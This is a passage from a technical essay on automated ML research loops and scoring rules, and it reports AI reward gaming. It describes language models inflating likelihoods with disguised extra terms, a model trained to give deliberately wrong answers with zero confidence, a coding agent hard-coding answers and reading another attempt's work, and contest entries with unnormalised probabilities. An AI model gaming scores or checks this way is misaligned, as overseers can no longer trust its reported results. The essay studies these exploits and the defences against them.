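The 12-layer model comes from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), code for training small language models cheaply. The project keeps a public leaderboard of how long it takes to train a model to GPT-2's quality on a machine with eight H100s. OpenAI took 168 hours to train GPT-2 in 2019. The leaderboard measures quality by CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

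Karpathy applied the agent's changes to a 24-layer model, and the time to GPT-2 quality fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 per cent. He also trained on fewer tokens, cutting the ratio of tokens to parameters from 9.5 to 8.7. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the scores of both versions:

| Version | Training time (hours) | Runs | Mean CORE | Validation bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's changes | 2.02 | 7 | 0.2571 | 0.71854 |
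| After the agent's changes | 1.80 | 5 | 0.2690 | 0.71808 |

The repeat runs are valuable because CORE is noisy. The seven runs before the changes used the same command, yet their scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, and three scored below GPT-2. If the later runs vary as much, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 0.003. The observed difference of 0.012 is nearly four times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

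This is a replication in new conditions rather than a test-set score for the 12-layer model. The deeper model trained for hours instead of minutes, and the agent had never received that model's CORE score as feedback. A change that won only because of a lucky 12-layer run would not be expected to help the deeper model, so at least some of the 20 changes must be real improvements.

Karpathy tested the changes as a bundle, so the experiment does not show how many of them helped. A few could have produced the whole gain while several others did nothing. The experiment also does not show how much selection inflated the 12-layer model's scores, because nobody reported that model's score on text the search had never used. The 24-layer model's bits per byte may not show this either, because both models were probably scored on nanochat's standard validation text. The changes also remain untested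 with other training data, on other hardware and in much larger models.

Some settings depend on scale. Earlier in 2026, Karpathy found that a batch size tuned on the 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and doubling it set a new record. In the early overnight sessions, the agent's largest single gain had come from halving the batch size. Smaller batches let the model take more steps in five minutes, so that gain may occur only in short runs. A change that speeds up early learning can also leave the model worse after long training, which can't be seen from a five-minute score.

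The largest improvement on the leaderboard up to that point came from a new training dataset, ClimbMix, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The autoresearch agent could not have found this improvement, because the data lie outside the file it edits. The improvement also could not be measured in validation bits per byte, because the switch changed the validation text along with the training text. According to nanochat, scores from before and after the switch should not be compared.

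In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project for fast training. Training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, and this time the agent's successful changes included new connections in the network as well as better settings.

### The objection about the validation set

A reader commenting on the log of the overnight run asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The reader argued that with enough agents and experiments, the settings would suit that set and might not carry over to a test set. adlrocha reports that Karpathy acknowledged the risk. The worry is sound in principle, and repeatedly choosing settings by their score on the same validation set can in theory do far more damage than anyone has seen in this project.

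A note under Karpathy's name also said that some earlier gains had not reproduced and that "these things are fragile." One gain came from a 5 per cent warm-up, a gradual increase in step size at the start of training. Another came from a random seed, which the agent had changed to 137 in an earlier session and kept after the score fell.

The seed has nothing to do with the validation set wearing out. Two different kinds of noise affect the score.

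Validation noise is the sampling error from scoring models on a finite text, and a long search can overfit to it. A larger validation set reduces this noise, but retraining the model does not, because the text stays the same. Suppose that two similar models differ by 0.3 nats on a typical token, in one direction or the other, and that the validation text has ten million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0001 nats per token, or roughly 0.00003 bits per byte. The true error is larger because words in the same document are related, but it is still much smaller than the noise in AutoStan's 200 points.

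Seed noise comes from training. The seed determines the initial parameters and often the order of the data, so the same code produces a slightly different model with each seed. Because these models would score differently even on unlimited text, the way to reduce seed noise is to average the scores of several training runs with different seeds, not to add validation data.

Autoresearch trains each candidate once and compares it with the best score so far, so it can accept a change, especially a small one, because of a lucky seed. Out of 126 runs of identical code, the best would beat the average by about 2.6 standard deviations. Once a lucky run becomes the score to beat, the agent will also reject later changes that help but had ordinary luck. Luck cannot easily explain the whole overnight gain, though. That would take a standard deviation of about 0.011 bits per byte between seeds, over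 1 per cent of the score, and Karpathy describes this metric as smooth.

### Crediting only gains larger than seed noise

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, added a check for seed noise to a similar loop. Their agent tunes the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. Before crediting any gain, they train the starting configuration with several seeds and compute the mean score μ₀ and the standard deviation σ. After the search, they retrain the best configurations with fresh seeds and compute a new mean μ_R. When lower scores are better, they credit the gain only if

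μ₀ − μ_R ≥ 2σ,

and only if every retrained network also meets the safety constraints.

The rule uses the standard deviation of single runs, σ, which makes it stricter than an ordinary significance test. With five seeds on each side, the standard error of the difference between the means is 0.63σ, so a gain of 2σ is more than three standard errors. The agent's configuration passed by about 15σ on a task of steering to a target in open space. The transfer to the 24-layer nanochat model would pass narrowly by the same rule, with a gain in CORE of 2.3 standard deviations.

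A strict threshold can miss progress that consists of many small steps, because each step can fall below 2σ even if their sum is large. Jain and Linares avoid this by applying the threshold only to the final result of the search. They then undo the agent's edits one at a time to find out which ones matter. In the steering task, five edits proved necessary. Undoing any one of four others made no difference, but undoing all four together made the result worse, so they kept all nine. Karpathy's bundle of 20 changes would be well suited to the same test.

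Fresh seeds do not protect against adaptation to the validation data. In the steering task, the score is an average over 128 held-out starting positions, and the search receives that average after every experiment. If the final check uses the same positions, a configuration that happens to suit them will score well under any seed.

Some agents measure seed noise without being asked. In an experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their instructions slightly overstated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise, and these runs were concentrated at the top of the results. In 42 runs the agent also found that the same code with the same seed gives slightly different losses, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so training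 two recipes on a shared seed can reveal smaller differences with the same amount of compute. That makes it an efficient way to screen ideas, but a gain seen on only one seed may be specific to that seed.

### Teams of specialist agents

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger searches of the same type. The work was divided among agents with different roles, such as architecture, optimisation and data. All the agents could read a shared record of earlier experiments, including failures. They could not edit the code that computed the scores, so they could not make it print a false score.

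The first language-model task was Parameter Golf, an OpenAI competition for models that fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes on eight H100s. Starting from a public entry at 1.0810 bits per byte, ten specialists reached 1.0722 after 900 trials, an improvement of 0.8 per cent. About nine-tenths of the improvement came in the first 200 trials. The total gain is larger than the 0.005 nats by which a new record must beat the old one. The competition also requires repeat runs because scores vary between them. But 1.0722 is the best score from a long search on one validation set, and selecting it will have made the result look somewhat better than it is.

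Ning and colleagues also compared ways of organising the search, with 200 trials each. Ten specialists reached 1.0731, ten agents without special roles 1.0745, and a single agent 1.0754. Without the shared record, the score fell only to 1.0774. The record plausibly helps, since an agent that cannot see past failures will repeat them. The advantage of specialists over general agents is only 0.0014 and comes from one search of each kind.

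The second task was to raise the CORE score of a 12-layer nanochat model within a fixed training time. The score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244, or 39 per cent, after 200 trials and only five accepted improvements. In one important step, an agent noticed that the attention code was slow on the GPUs in use and replaced it. Later agents used the time saved to train on more tokens. The gain is almost four times the full range of scores across Karpathy's seven identical runs, although those used a larger model. Part of the gain came from starting with code that was slow on that particular hardware. In Karpathy's transfer, CORE served as an independent check, but it could not do so here because it was the feedback.

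### A loop with no held-out data

It is easy to copy Karpathy's design but leave out its validation set. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used the loop to build software for an app that checks recitations of the Quran from memory. The program takes an automatic transcript of a recording and has to identify the verses, divide the transcript between them, and reject recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the three kinds of error, not a log score, and lower is better.

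Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each made three attempts from a blank program. Every attempt had the same instructions and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. This first study had no held-out set. The agents received their score on the same 258 recordings they could inspect, and the error report included the correct verse numbers for each mistake.

All six attempts reached much the same general algorithm. Claude then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with an average score of 0.078, and declined to write special cases for individual recordings. Codex continued for 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007, partly by memorising answers, which the instructions did not forbid. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript and returned its answer.

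In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues set aside 107 recordings as a test set and left 151 for the agents to work on. They told the agents about the split, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated each attempt from the others. They added the isolation because Codex had used a shared code history to read another attempt's work, and Claude had saved notes for future runs. Memorised verse numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, nobody can tell which was responsible.

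| Agent | First study: average score | Second study: score on visible recordings | Second study: test score without the rejection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.078 | 0.069 | 0.121 |
| Codex | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.085 |

The last column leaves out the rejection of non-recitations because the test set had only two, so a single mistake by Codex added 0.5 to one of its scores. Even in the second study, the feedback came from recordings that the agents could read, so neither study shows what happens when an agent sees only a held-out score. The studies do show that a large gap between the two scores doesn't necessarily mean a worse program. Codex's scores worsened more on the test set than Claude's, yet its programs identified and divided the verses more accurately there.

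The app now uses one of these programs, which scored 0.079 on the full test measure, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it replaced. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the program by its test score, so the test set served as a validation set for that final choice. Because they had so few programs to choose from, the resulting bias is small compared with the difference between the two scores.

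## Language models trained to forecast with proper scoring rules as the reward

The searches described so far use the score only to choose which changes to keep. A score can also train a model directly, through reinforcement learning. The model reads a question about a future event, reasons in text and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule converts the probability into a reward, and the training algorithm makes reasoning that earned high rewards more likely. These questions are training data, so improvement has to be measured on other questions, ideally about later events.

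The developer's choice of strictly proper rule matters because a trained model's forecasts will usually not match the true probabilities.

### The Brier, spherical and continuous ranked probability scores

For a yes-or-no event with forecast p, where the outcome y is 1 or 0, the Brier score is (p − y)². Brier's original version also counts the squared error for "no", which doubles the result. The spherical score is

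−f(y) / √(Σ f(i)²),

where f(y) is the probability given to the outcome that occurred and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It lies between −1 and 0, and as before, lower is better.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies to numerical outcomes. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y was at most x and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "at most x", added up over every x. Waghmare and Ziegel describe it as the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued variables. It is much more forgiving of outliers than the log score. An outlier 12 units from the curve, which would cost a normal forecast in AutoStan's regression about 288 nats, has a CRPS of just under 12 units, because the penalty grows only in proportion to the distance.

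### Agreement about the truth, disagreement about errors

Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.05. One forecaster says 0.0001 and another says 0.2.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (nats) | Expected spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the truth) | 0.0475 | 0.20 | −0.951 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0500 | 0.46 | −0.950 |
| 0.2 | 0.0700 | 0.29 | −0.934 |

All three rules put the truth first. The Brier and spherical scores then prefer 0.0001, while the log score prefers 0.2.

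Betting explains the difference. Imagine a ticket that costs t and pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who trusts the forecast p will make the wrong trade at every price between p and the true probability q, and will lose |t − q| per ticket on average. The excess of the expected score over the truth's score is a weighted total of these losses:

∫ (t − q) w(t) dt, taken from q to p.

The Brier score's weight w(t) is the same at every price. The log score's weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 250 times as large at a price of 0.001 as at 0.5. The log score therefore suits someone who will insure against rare disasters, while the Brier score suits someone who expects to bet at all kinds of odds.

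Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, compared forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. Both get the same expected Brier score, but the less certain forecast gets a better expected log score, and the more certain one gets a better expected spherical score. For example, if the true probability is 0.05, a forecast of 0.09 gets a better expected log score than 0.01, while 0.01 gets a very slightly better expected spherical score.

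When all the candidates in a search are imperfect, these preferences determine which errors remain in the model. If a change moved a model's forecasts for such events from 0.2 to 0.0001, a search on the Brier score would keep it and a search on the log score would revert it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this disagreement remains even with infinite data, so more held-out data would not resolve it. The developer should therefore choose the rule based on how the forecasts will be used, but *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on this choice "very sparse".

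### Capping the log score

The log score's penalty has no upper limit. A forecast of one in a million receives a penalty of 13.8 nats if the event happens, about the same as the total for 20 forecasts of 50 per cent. In reinforcement learning, one such forecast can dominate the update from a whole batch of questions, so practical systems limit the penalty. Generalisation bounds also usually assume a bounded score.

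*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) clips every stated probability to the range 0.001 to 0.999 before computing the log score, which limits the penalty to 6.91 nats. The rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because a forecast of one in a billion gets the same score as one of 0.001.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) caps the log score differently in some of its experiments. It leaves the forecast unchanged and raises only the probability of the outcome that occurred, to at least 0.001. They prove that this version is not proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0005. A forecaster who says 0 gets a perfect score when the event doesn't happen, and the same capped penalty as an honest forecaster when it does. Saying 0 scores better on average than reporting the true probability for any true probability up to about 0.0027. The gain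 is tiny, but it affects the rare events for which someone might have chosen the log score over the Brier score, which needs no cap.

The unbounded penalty causes a different problem when the model can influence the event it is predicting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer a question and state its confidence. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the log score would not work here. A model can always score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. With the Brier score, an honest attempt with a chance p of being right averages p², which is never worse. With the log score, an honest attempt with a 50 per cent chance of being right averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the deliberately wrong answer scores higher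 whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 per cent.

Without the point for correctness, the best strategy under either rule is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when Qwen 3, a small open-weight model, was trained on maths problems with the Brier score or log loss as its reward, it answered under 2 per cent of the test problems correctly, with almost perfect Brier scores. Forecasting news events avoids this problem because the model cannot change their outcomes.

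### Five rules compared on news questions

*Future-as-Label* showed that training on the log score can improve a language model's forecasts. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions they had generated from news articles, giving the model only articles published before each prediction date. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its log score fell from 0.721 to 0.574 nats and its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better for both). The untrained model's log score was worse than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast, which scores 0.693. The training predictions end on 30 January 2025 and the test predictions start on 1 February, but some training events may have resolved during the test period because forecasts ran up to several weeks ahead.

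In a follow-up, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times, each time with a different reward. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for the final evaluation, all from news between July 2024 and January 2026. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family, in which the designer chooses the weight w(t) described above. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most on probabilities near 0.5.

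In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, computed in ten bins. AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. Higher is better only in the AUC column.

| Reward | Log score (nats) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
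| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained model | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training mattered far more than the choice between the log and Brier scores as the reward. Either reward improved the Brier score by about 0.021, and the two trained models differed by only 0.0005. The Beta(8,8) rule did clearly worse on calibration. One might expect this, because it hardly penalises errors at low probabilities and only about 28 per cent of the events happened.

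The smaller differences are not reliable. When Turtel and colleagues evaluated one response per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model had the best log score, Brier score and calibration. They also repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The log reward then had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the Brier reward no longer had the higher AUC. But all three log-trained models still had better log scores than all three Brier-trained ones, although the closest pair differed by only 0.001.

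Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into less bias, less random noise and better use of information. They estimate that better use of information contributed more under the Brier reward and less noise contributed more under the log reward, and this difference held with different seeds. But the Brier-trained model in the main comparison wrote 1,089 tokens per forecast against 454, so longer reasoning could explain its better use of information.

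Unlike *Future-as-Label*, the paper does not state that the 965 evaluation questions came after the training questions. If the two sets overlap in time, a model could have learned from a training question how a closely related evaluation question turned out. This would inflate the gain over the untrained model more than it would affect the comparison between rules, since all five models used the same split.

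### Why the standard deviation had to go

These systems use variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides the differences from the average by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues dropped this step because it makes the size of the update depend on which forecasts are in the group, so training no longer preserves the scoring rule's incentives.

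For example, suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and half the group's forecasts are 0.1 and half are 0.3. Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score. If the event happens, 0.3 beats the group average by 0.16. If it does not, 0.1 beats the average by 0.04, but this happens four times as often, so the updates cancel over many such questions. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes both margins 1. The updates then no longer cancel, because four out of five favour 0.1, and the model drifts towards overconfidence.

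Ye and colleagues prove a general version for events with any number of outcomes. Subtracting the group's average score doesn't change the expected direction of the update. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation moves the target from the true probabilities q(k) to probabilities proportional to q(k)/σ(k), where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's scores when outcome k occurs. In the example, the target falls from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

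They tested this by training with and without the division. With the capped log score as the reward, the division worsened the final Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779. With the Brier score as the reward, the division worsened it from 0.673 to 0.763. Accuracy, the share of questions where the outcome forecast as most likely occurred, did not differ significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

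### AlphaBet: searching for evidence before forecasting

In AlphaBet, a model finds its own evidence by searching an archive of dated news and reading articles, runs calculations, and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts each event at several dates before the event resolves, with access only to articles published by then, and receives a reward based on the Brier score for each forecast. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecast dates run from August 2025, just after the model's release, to February 2026.

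They chose settings and checkpoints on a separate validation set of 80 events, then tested on 230 events that closed between March and May 2026. Of the studies described here, this is the cleanest test on later events. The Brier score, which here sums over all outcomes and can reach 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and accuracy rose from 41.6 to 50.5 per cent. On FutureX, a separate benchmark covering the same months, the Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528. The model still trailed the market's forecasts by 0.40 nats, down from 0.73 before training.

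Training on several forecast dates per event helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Keeping the forecasting model fixed and switching to the articles that the trained model had found improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, the skill that a proper score rewards most directly.

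### A Brier score for the whole answer distribution

A model does not have to state a probability to receive a proper score. If it answers a maths problem many times, the share of samples with each final answer forms a distribution q. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, treats this distribution as a forecast of the correct answer. The usual reward is 1 for a correct sample and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of the correct answer, q(a*). If B is the Brier score summed over all answers, then

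q(a*) = ½(1 − B) + ½ Σ q(a)².

The last term is half the probability that two samples agree, whether or not they are right. Ordinary training therefore rewards agreement between samples as well as a good forecast.

Suppose a model cannot yet distinguish two kinds of problem, and the answer is A for 70 per cent of the problems and B for the rest. The usual reward is highest if the model always outputs A, but then it never produces a correct B to learn from. The Brier score is best if the model outputs A 70 per cent of the time. Fan's method, proper scoring policy optimisation (PSPO), removes the agreement term by subtracting from each sample's reward the share of the other samples with the same answer. PSPO gradually restores the term in the last fifth of training because users usually want a single best answer.

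Subtracting the group's average needs more care here than in forecasting because each reward depends on the other samples. With groups of eight, ordinary subtraction would leave a seventh of the agreement term in place, so Fan derives a correction that removes it.

So far the evidence for PSPO comes from simulations. One was designed to favour PSPO by having the model learn to distinguish problems much more slowly than it learns to repeat common answers. In that simulation, at least one of 16 samples was correct on 95.8 per cent of test problems with PSPO, against 86.6 per cent with GRPO. A single sample was correct slightly less often with PSPO (75.4 per cent) than with GRPO (76.9 per cent). Fan ran GRPO on real language models to diagnose its errors, but tests of PSPO on large models are still in progress. Neither the maths problems nor the simulations involve dated events, so neither measures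 improvement on events after the training data.

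## Programs that raise their likelihood without fitting the data

In the forecasting systems above, a model produced a probability and separate code scored it. A probabilistic program, such as the ones AutoStan's agent writes, usually computes the density of the data itself and reports the result. This density must integrate to one, but ordinary modelling languages do not enforce that. A program that doubles its density everywhere lowers its log score by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per point without predicting any better. That is more than seven times the improvement AutoStan's agent made on its main regression between its first serious attempt and its last.

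Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, call this failure likelihood hacking. Let Z(y) be the likelihood that a program reports for a dataset y, averaged over the program's unknown parameters. In a proper model, the likelihoods of all the datasets that could have occurred add up to one. A program hacks its likelihood if

∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

for at least one setting of its other inputs. For discrete data the integral is a sum. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, or on whether the score improves.

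The table applies it to a single observation with normal noise and a standard deviation of 1.

| What the program does with the observation | Total mass |
|---|---|
| Scores it once | 1 |
| Scores it under the sum of two identical densities | 2 |
| Scores it twice | 0.28 |
| Scores it once and adds 5 to the log likelihood | 148 |

Scoring the observation twice squares its density. Here that worsens the average score, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total mass would be 2.8 and the average score would improve by 0.88 nats. Double counting improves the average score when densities are typically above 1, so changing the unit of measurement can make it raise the score instead of lowering it.

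### Three coin flips

Karwowski and colleagues trained a language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, by reinforcement learning to see whether it would find such programs. It wrote programs in PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian statistics, to model datasets that each consisted of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. In each training step, it wrote 160 programs for each of five datasets. The reward was the log likelihood that a program reported for its dataset, so higher is better in this experiment.

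Inflated likelihoods are easy to detect with coin flips. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a program whose likelihoods are valid probabilities cannot receive a reward above 0. There are only eight possible datasets, so one can run a program on all of them and check whether the probabilities sum to 1. The textbook model, which treats every bias as equally likely beforehand, gives probability 1/4 to three heads, 1/4 to three tails, and 1/12 to each of the six mixed sequences, for a total of 1. Its reward is −1.39 or −2.48 nats, depending on the flips. Because PyMC estimated the likelihoods by simulation, Karwowski and colleagues flagged a program only if the logarithm of its total differed from 0 by more than 0.05.

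The two training runs lasted 29 and 28 steps. Every five steps, the researchers applied the check to five to ten programs. At step 5 in each run, one of the eight programs checked was not normalised. The highest rewards were between 7 and 20 nats, and the researchers had capped rewards at 20 to keep training stable.

Every program with a reward above 3 nats added an extra term to its log likelihood, which PyMC allows through its `Potential` function. In the simplest case, the term was a constant of 9.21 nats, which multiplies the likelihood of every dataset by 10,000. Other programs added a bonus for particular values of the coin's bias. Some terms had labels such as "regularisation" or "smoothness", so a hasty reader could mistake them for standard practice.

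One program computed the coin's bias from the flips and then scored the same flips with that bias, using no extra term. Taken to the extreme, this method gives each of the eight datasets a probability of 1, so the probabilities sum to 8 instead of 1. The reward is then 0, which a program with valid probabilities could also earn by correctly predicting one dataset with certainty. A check that flags only impossible rewards would therefore miss this exploit, but summing the probabilities over all eight datasets reveals it.

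### How common the exploits were

Few programs behaved this way. Of the 34,564 valid programs in the two runs, 106 (0.3 per cent) had a positive reward, and about 4 per cent contained a `Potential` term of any kind. For comparison, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,400 outputs from seven untrained language models, and a rule-based classifier flagged 11 (0.8 per cent).

These figures do not clearly show how much the training increased the behaviour, because the seven models did not include the trained one and the classifier looked for more than `Potential` terms. One exploit, worth 7.62 nats, appeared at step 0 of its run, and the instructions listed `Potential` among the permitted functions. The experiment does show that a small model can easily produce such programs and that the reward favours them.

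Even a rare exploit can ruin a search that keeps the best candidate. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model only a little after each batch, so a few exploits may have no lasting effect. But a keep-or-revert loop would keep a program with a false gain of 7 nats, and then reject every real improvement that scored lower.

### The same exploit on held-out data

The coin-flip rewards came from training data, but scoring on held-out data would not prevent the inflation, because a program that inflates its density does so on new points too.

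Karwowski and colleagues demonstrated this in a second experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Stan programs for a regression with one input. The reward was the average log density of eight held-out points. The evaluator computed it by adding each held-out point to the eight training points and measuring how much the program's log likelihood rose. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.3, so the true distribution would average about −2.25 nats. The average reward was −2.86, but one program scored 1,841.57. It added the squared errors of its predictions to the log likelihood, whereas a Gaussian model subtracts a multiple of them. Its density therefore grew as its predictions got worse, and its total mass was infinite.

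Such programs never dominated the run. The model's output narrowed to a small set of ordinary regressions. The share of program groups containing an exploit trended upward, but too weakly to distinguish from zero. At least one of the model's prompts also helped it write such programs, by recommending unnormalised terms as a "high-score pattern" and giving an example that scored the data twice.

### Three rules that force the total to one

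Karwowski and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the language in which the programs are written. They define a small language with three rules:

- A program must observe each data point exactly once, and may not use it for anything else beforehand.
- It may not add free terms to the log likelihood.
- It may not add densities together, although it may mix them with weights that sum to one.

With two data points, a program that follows the rules has a likelihood of the form q(y₁) q(y₂ | y₁). The second factor may depend on y₁, because the program can use a data point freely once it has observed it. Integrating over y₂ first gives

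∫∫ q(y₁) q(y₂ | y₁) dy₂ dy₁ = ∫ q(y₁) dy₁ = 1.

For a longer dataset, the same step removes one point at a time. Unknown parameters don't affect the result, because if the total is one for every parameter value, its average over a prior that integrates to one is also one.

This argument fails if a program breaks any of the rules. Observing a point twice squares its factor, a free term multiplies the whole expression, and a sum of two densities integrates to two. If the program could use y₂ before observing it, the forecast for y₂ could depend on y₂ itself, as in the program that computed the coin's bias from the flips. The inner integral might then not equal one.

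Once the total is one, the earlier proof that no forecast beats the truth on average applies to the program's score again.

### What the checkers caught

The researchers built two checkers on these ideas. SafePyMC inspects a finished PyMC model and rejects it if it contains a `Potential` term or a custom density, or if its observations do not come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked set and accepted the one legitimate model tested with them. Among 37,339 valid programs from several training runs, it rejected all 116 that had positive rewards.

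This is a fairly easy test, because the hand-picked exploits relied on `Potential` terms, which SafePyMC bans. Testing one honest model also gives little evidence about false alarms. Karwowski and colleagues say that SafePyMC can never be complete, because Python lets a program alter its own model while it runs.

SafeStan checks Stan programs before they run, and Stan's narrower syntax allows firmer guarantees. For one 12-step training run, the researchers translated the model's PyMC programs into Stan and applied a lightweight version of the checker and a simple text filter. They penalised eight of 4,800 programs. Three broke the rules, and the other five only mentioned `Potential` in a comment.

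In training runs with a check, none of the 638 sampled programs failed the eight-dataset test. In runs without one, 11 of 961 failed. That rate would have produced about seven failures among the 638, so the checks probably helped. But 420 of the 638 came from runs where the check was another language model acting as a judge. Only 218 came from SafeStan runs, and the absence of failures in a sample that small could be luck.

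### What the rules cost and what they miss

To measure how much SafeStan restricts ordinary modelling, Karwowski and colleagues had a language model translate 1,163 published Stan models. Of these, 315 needed no change and 406 needed only mechanical changes, so 62 per cent were compatible. They ran both versions of the compatible models to confirm that the results matched. Compatibility varied by source, from 88 per cent of one statistician's case studies to 49 per cent of a standard benchmark collection.

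Two common practices account for 204 of the remaining models, and allowing for them would raise the figure to about 80 per cent. One is writing finite mixtures as free terms in the log likelihood, which modellers do because Stan has no built-in mixture operator. AutoStan's best regression model was a mixture written this way, and the current SafeStan would reject it. Adding a mixture operator would solve the problem, since a mixture with proper weights is normalised.

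The other is the flat prior, which gives equal weight to every value in an unlimited range. It does not integrate to one, so the model has no valid likelihood for the dataset as a whole. The model's predictions for new points can still be normalised after it is fitted to some data. A search that uses only held-out predictions could therefore allow flat priors, as long as something else guarantees the predictive density is valid.

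The rules do not cover errors in computation. A numerical overflow can give a valid program a false likelihood, and when the evaluator has to approximate the likelihood, a program may score well because the approximation fails.

A program can also inflate a held-out score that is computed as the difference between two log likelihoods, as in the Stan experiment, by treating the number of observations as an ordinary input. It could assume enormous noise when it receives the eight training points and realistic noise when it receives nine points, including the held-out one. Both versions would be normalised and would satisfy all three rules, but the difference between their log likelihoods would be far too high. The researchers' numerical audit would detect this because it integrates the held-out density itself over all possible values of the new point, but they ran it on only a small share of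 the programs.

Summing over every possible dataset is the most direct check, but it is rarely practical. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, but 200 flips have about 10^60.

### Unnormalised entries in Parameter Golf

The same fault appeared in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026. Entries competed on bits per byte, which is a valid log score only if the probabilities for the next token sum to one. Some entries computed a probability only for the token that came next, so they never computed the sum.

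Many of these entries used a cache. As the program worked through the validation text, it counted how often each token had followed each short sequence in the part already scored. It then estimated a token's probability by dividing its count after the current sequence by the number of times that sequence had occurred. This is sensible in principle because web text repeats itself, but the programs kept their counts in hash tables, where unrelated sequences can share a slot and their counts add up. In an extreme case, a sequence has occurred five times and shared slots have raised the count for every token to at least five. If the program caps the ratio at 1, whichever token comes next gets a probability of 1, so the probabilities across a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens sum to 1,024 instead of 1.

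RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported 0.1003 bits per byte for an entry with such a cache. The score was 1.127 before the cache and some further training during evaluation were added. A genuine score of 0.1003 would mean compressing web text to an eightieth of its size. Three training runs with different seeds all scored between 0.1002 and 0.1003, so the usual check for a lucky seed did not reveal the problem. The organisers disallowed the entry because hashed caches "do not renormalize correctly" and because it used the next token to set how the cache was mixed with the model.

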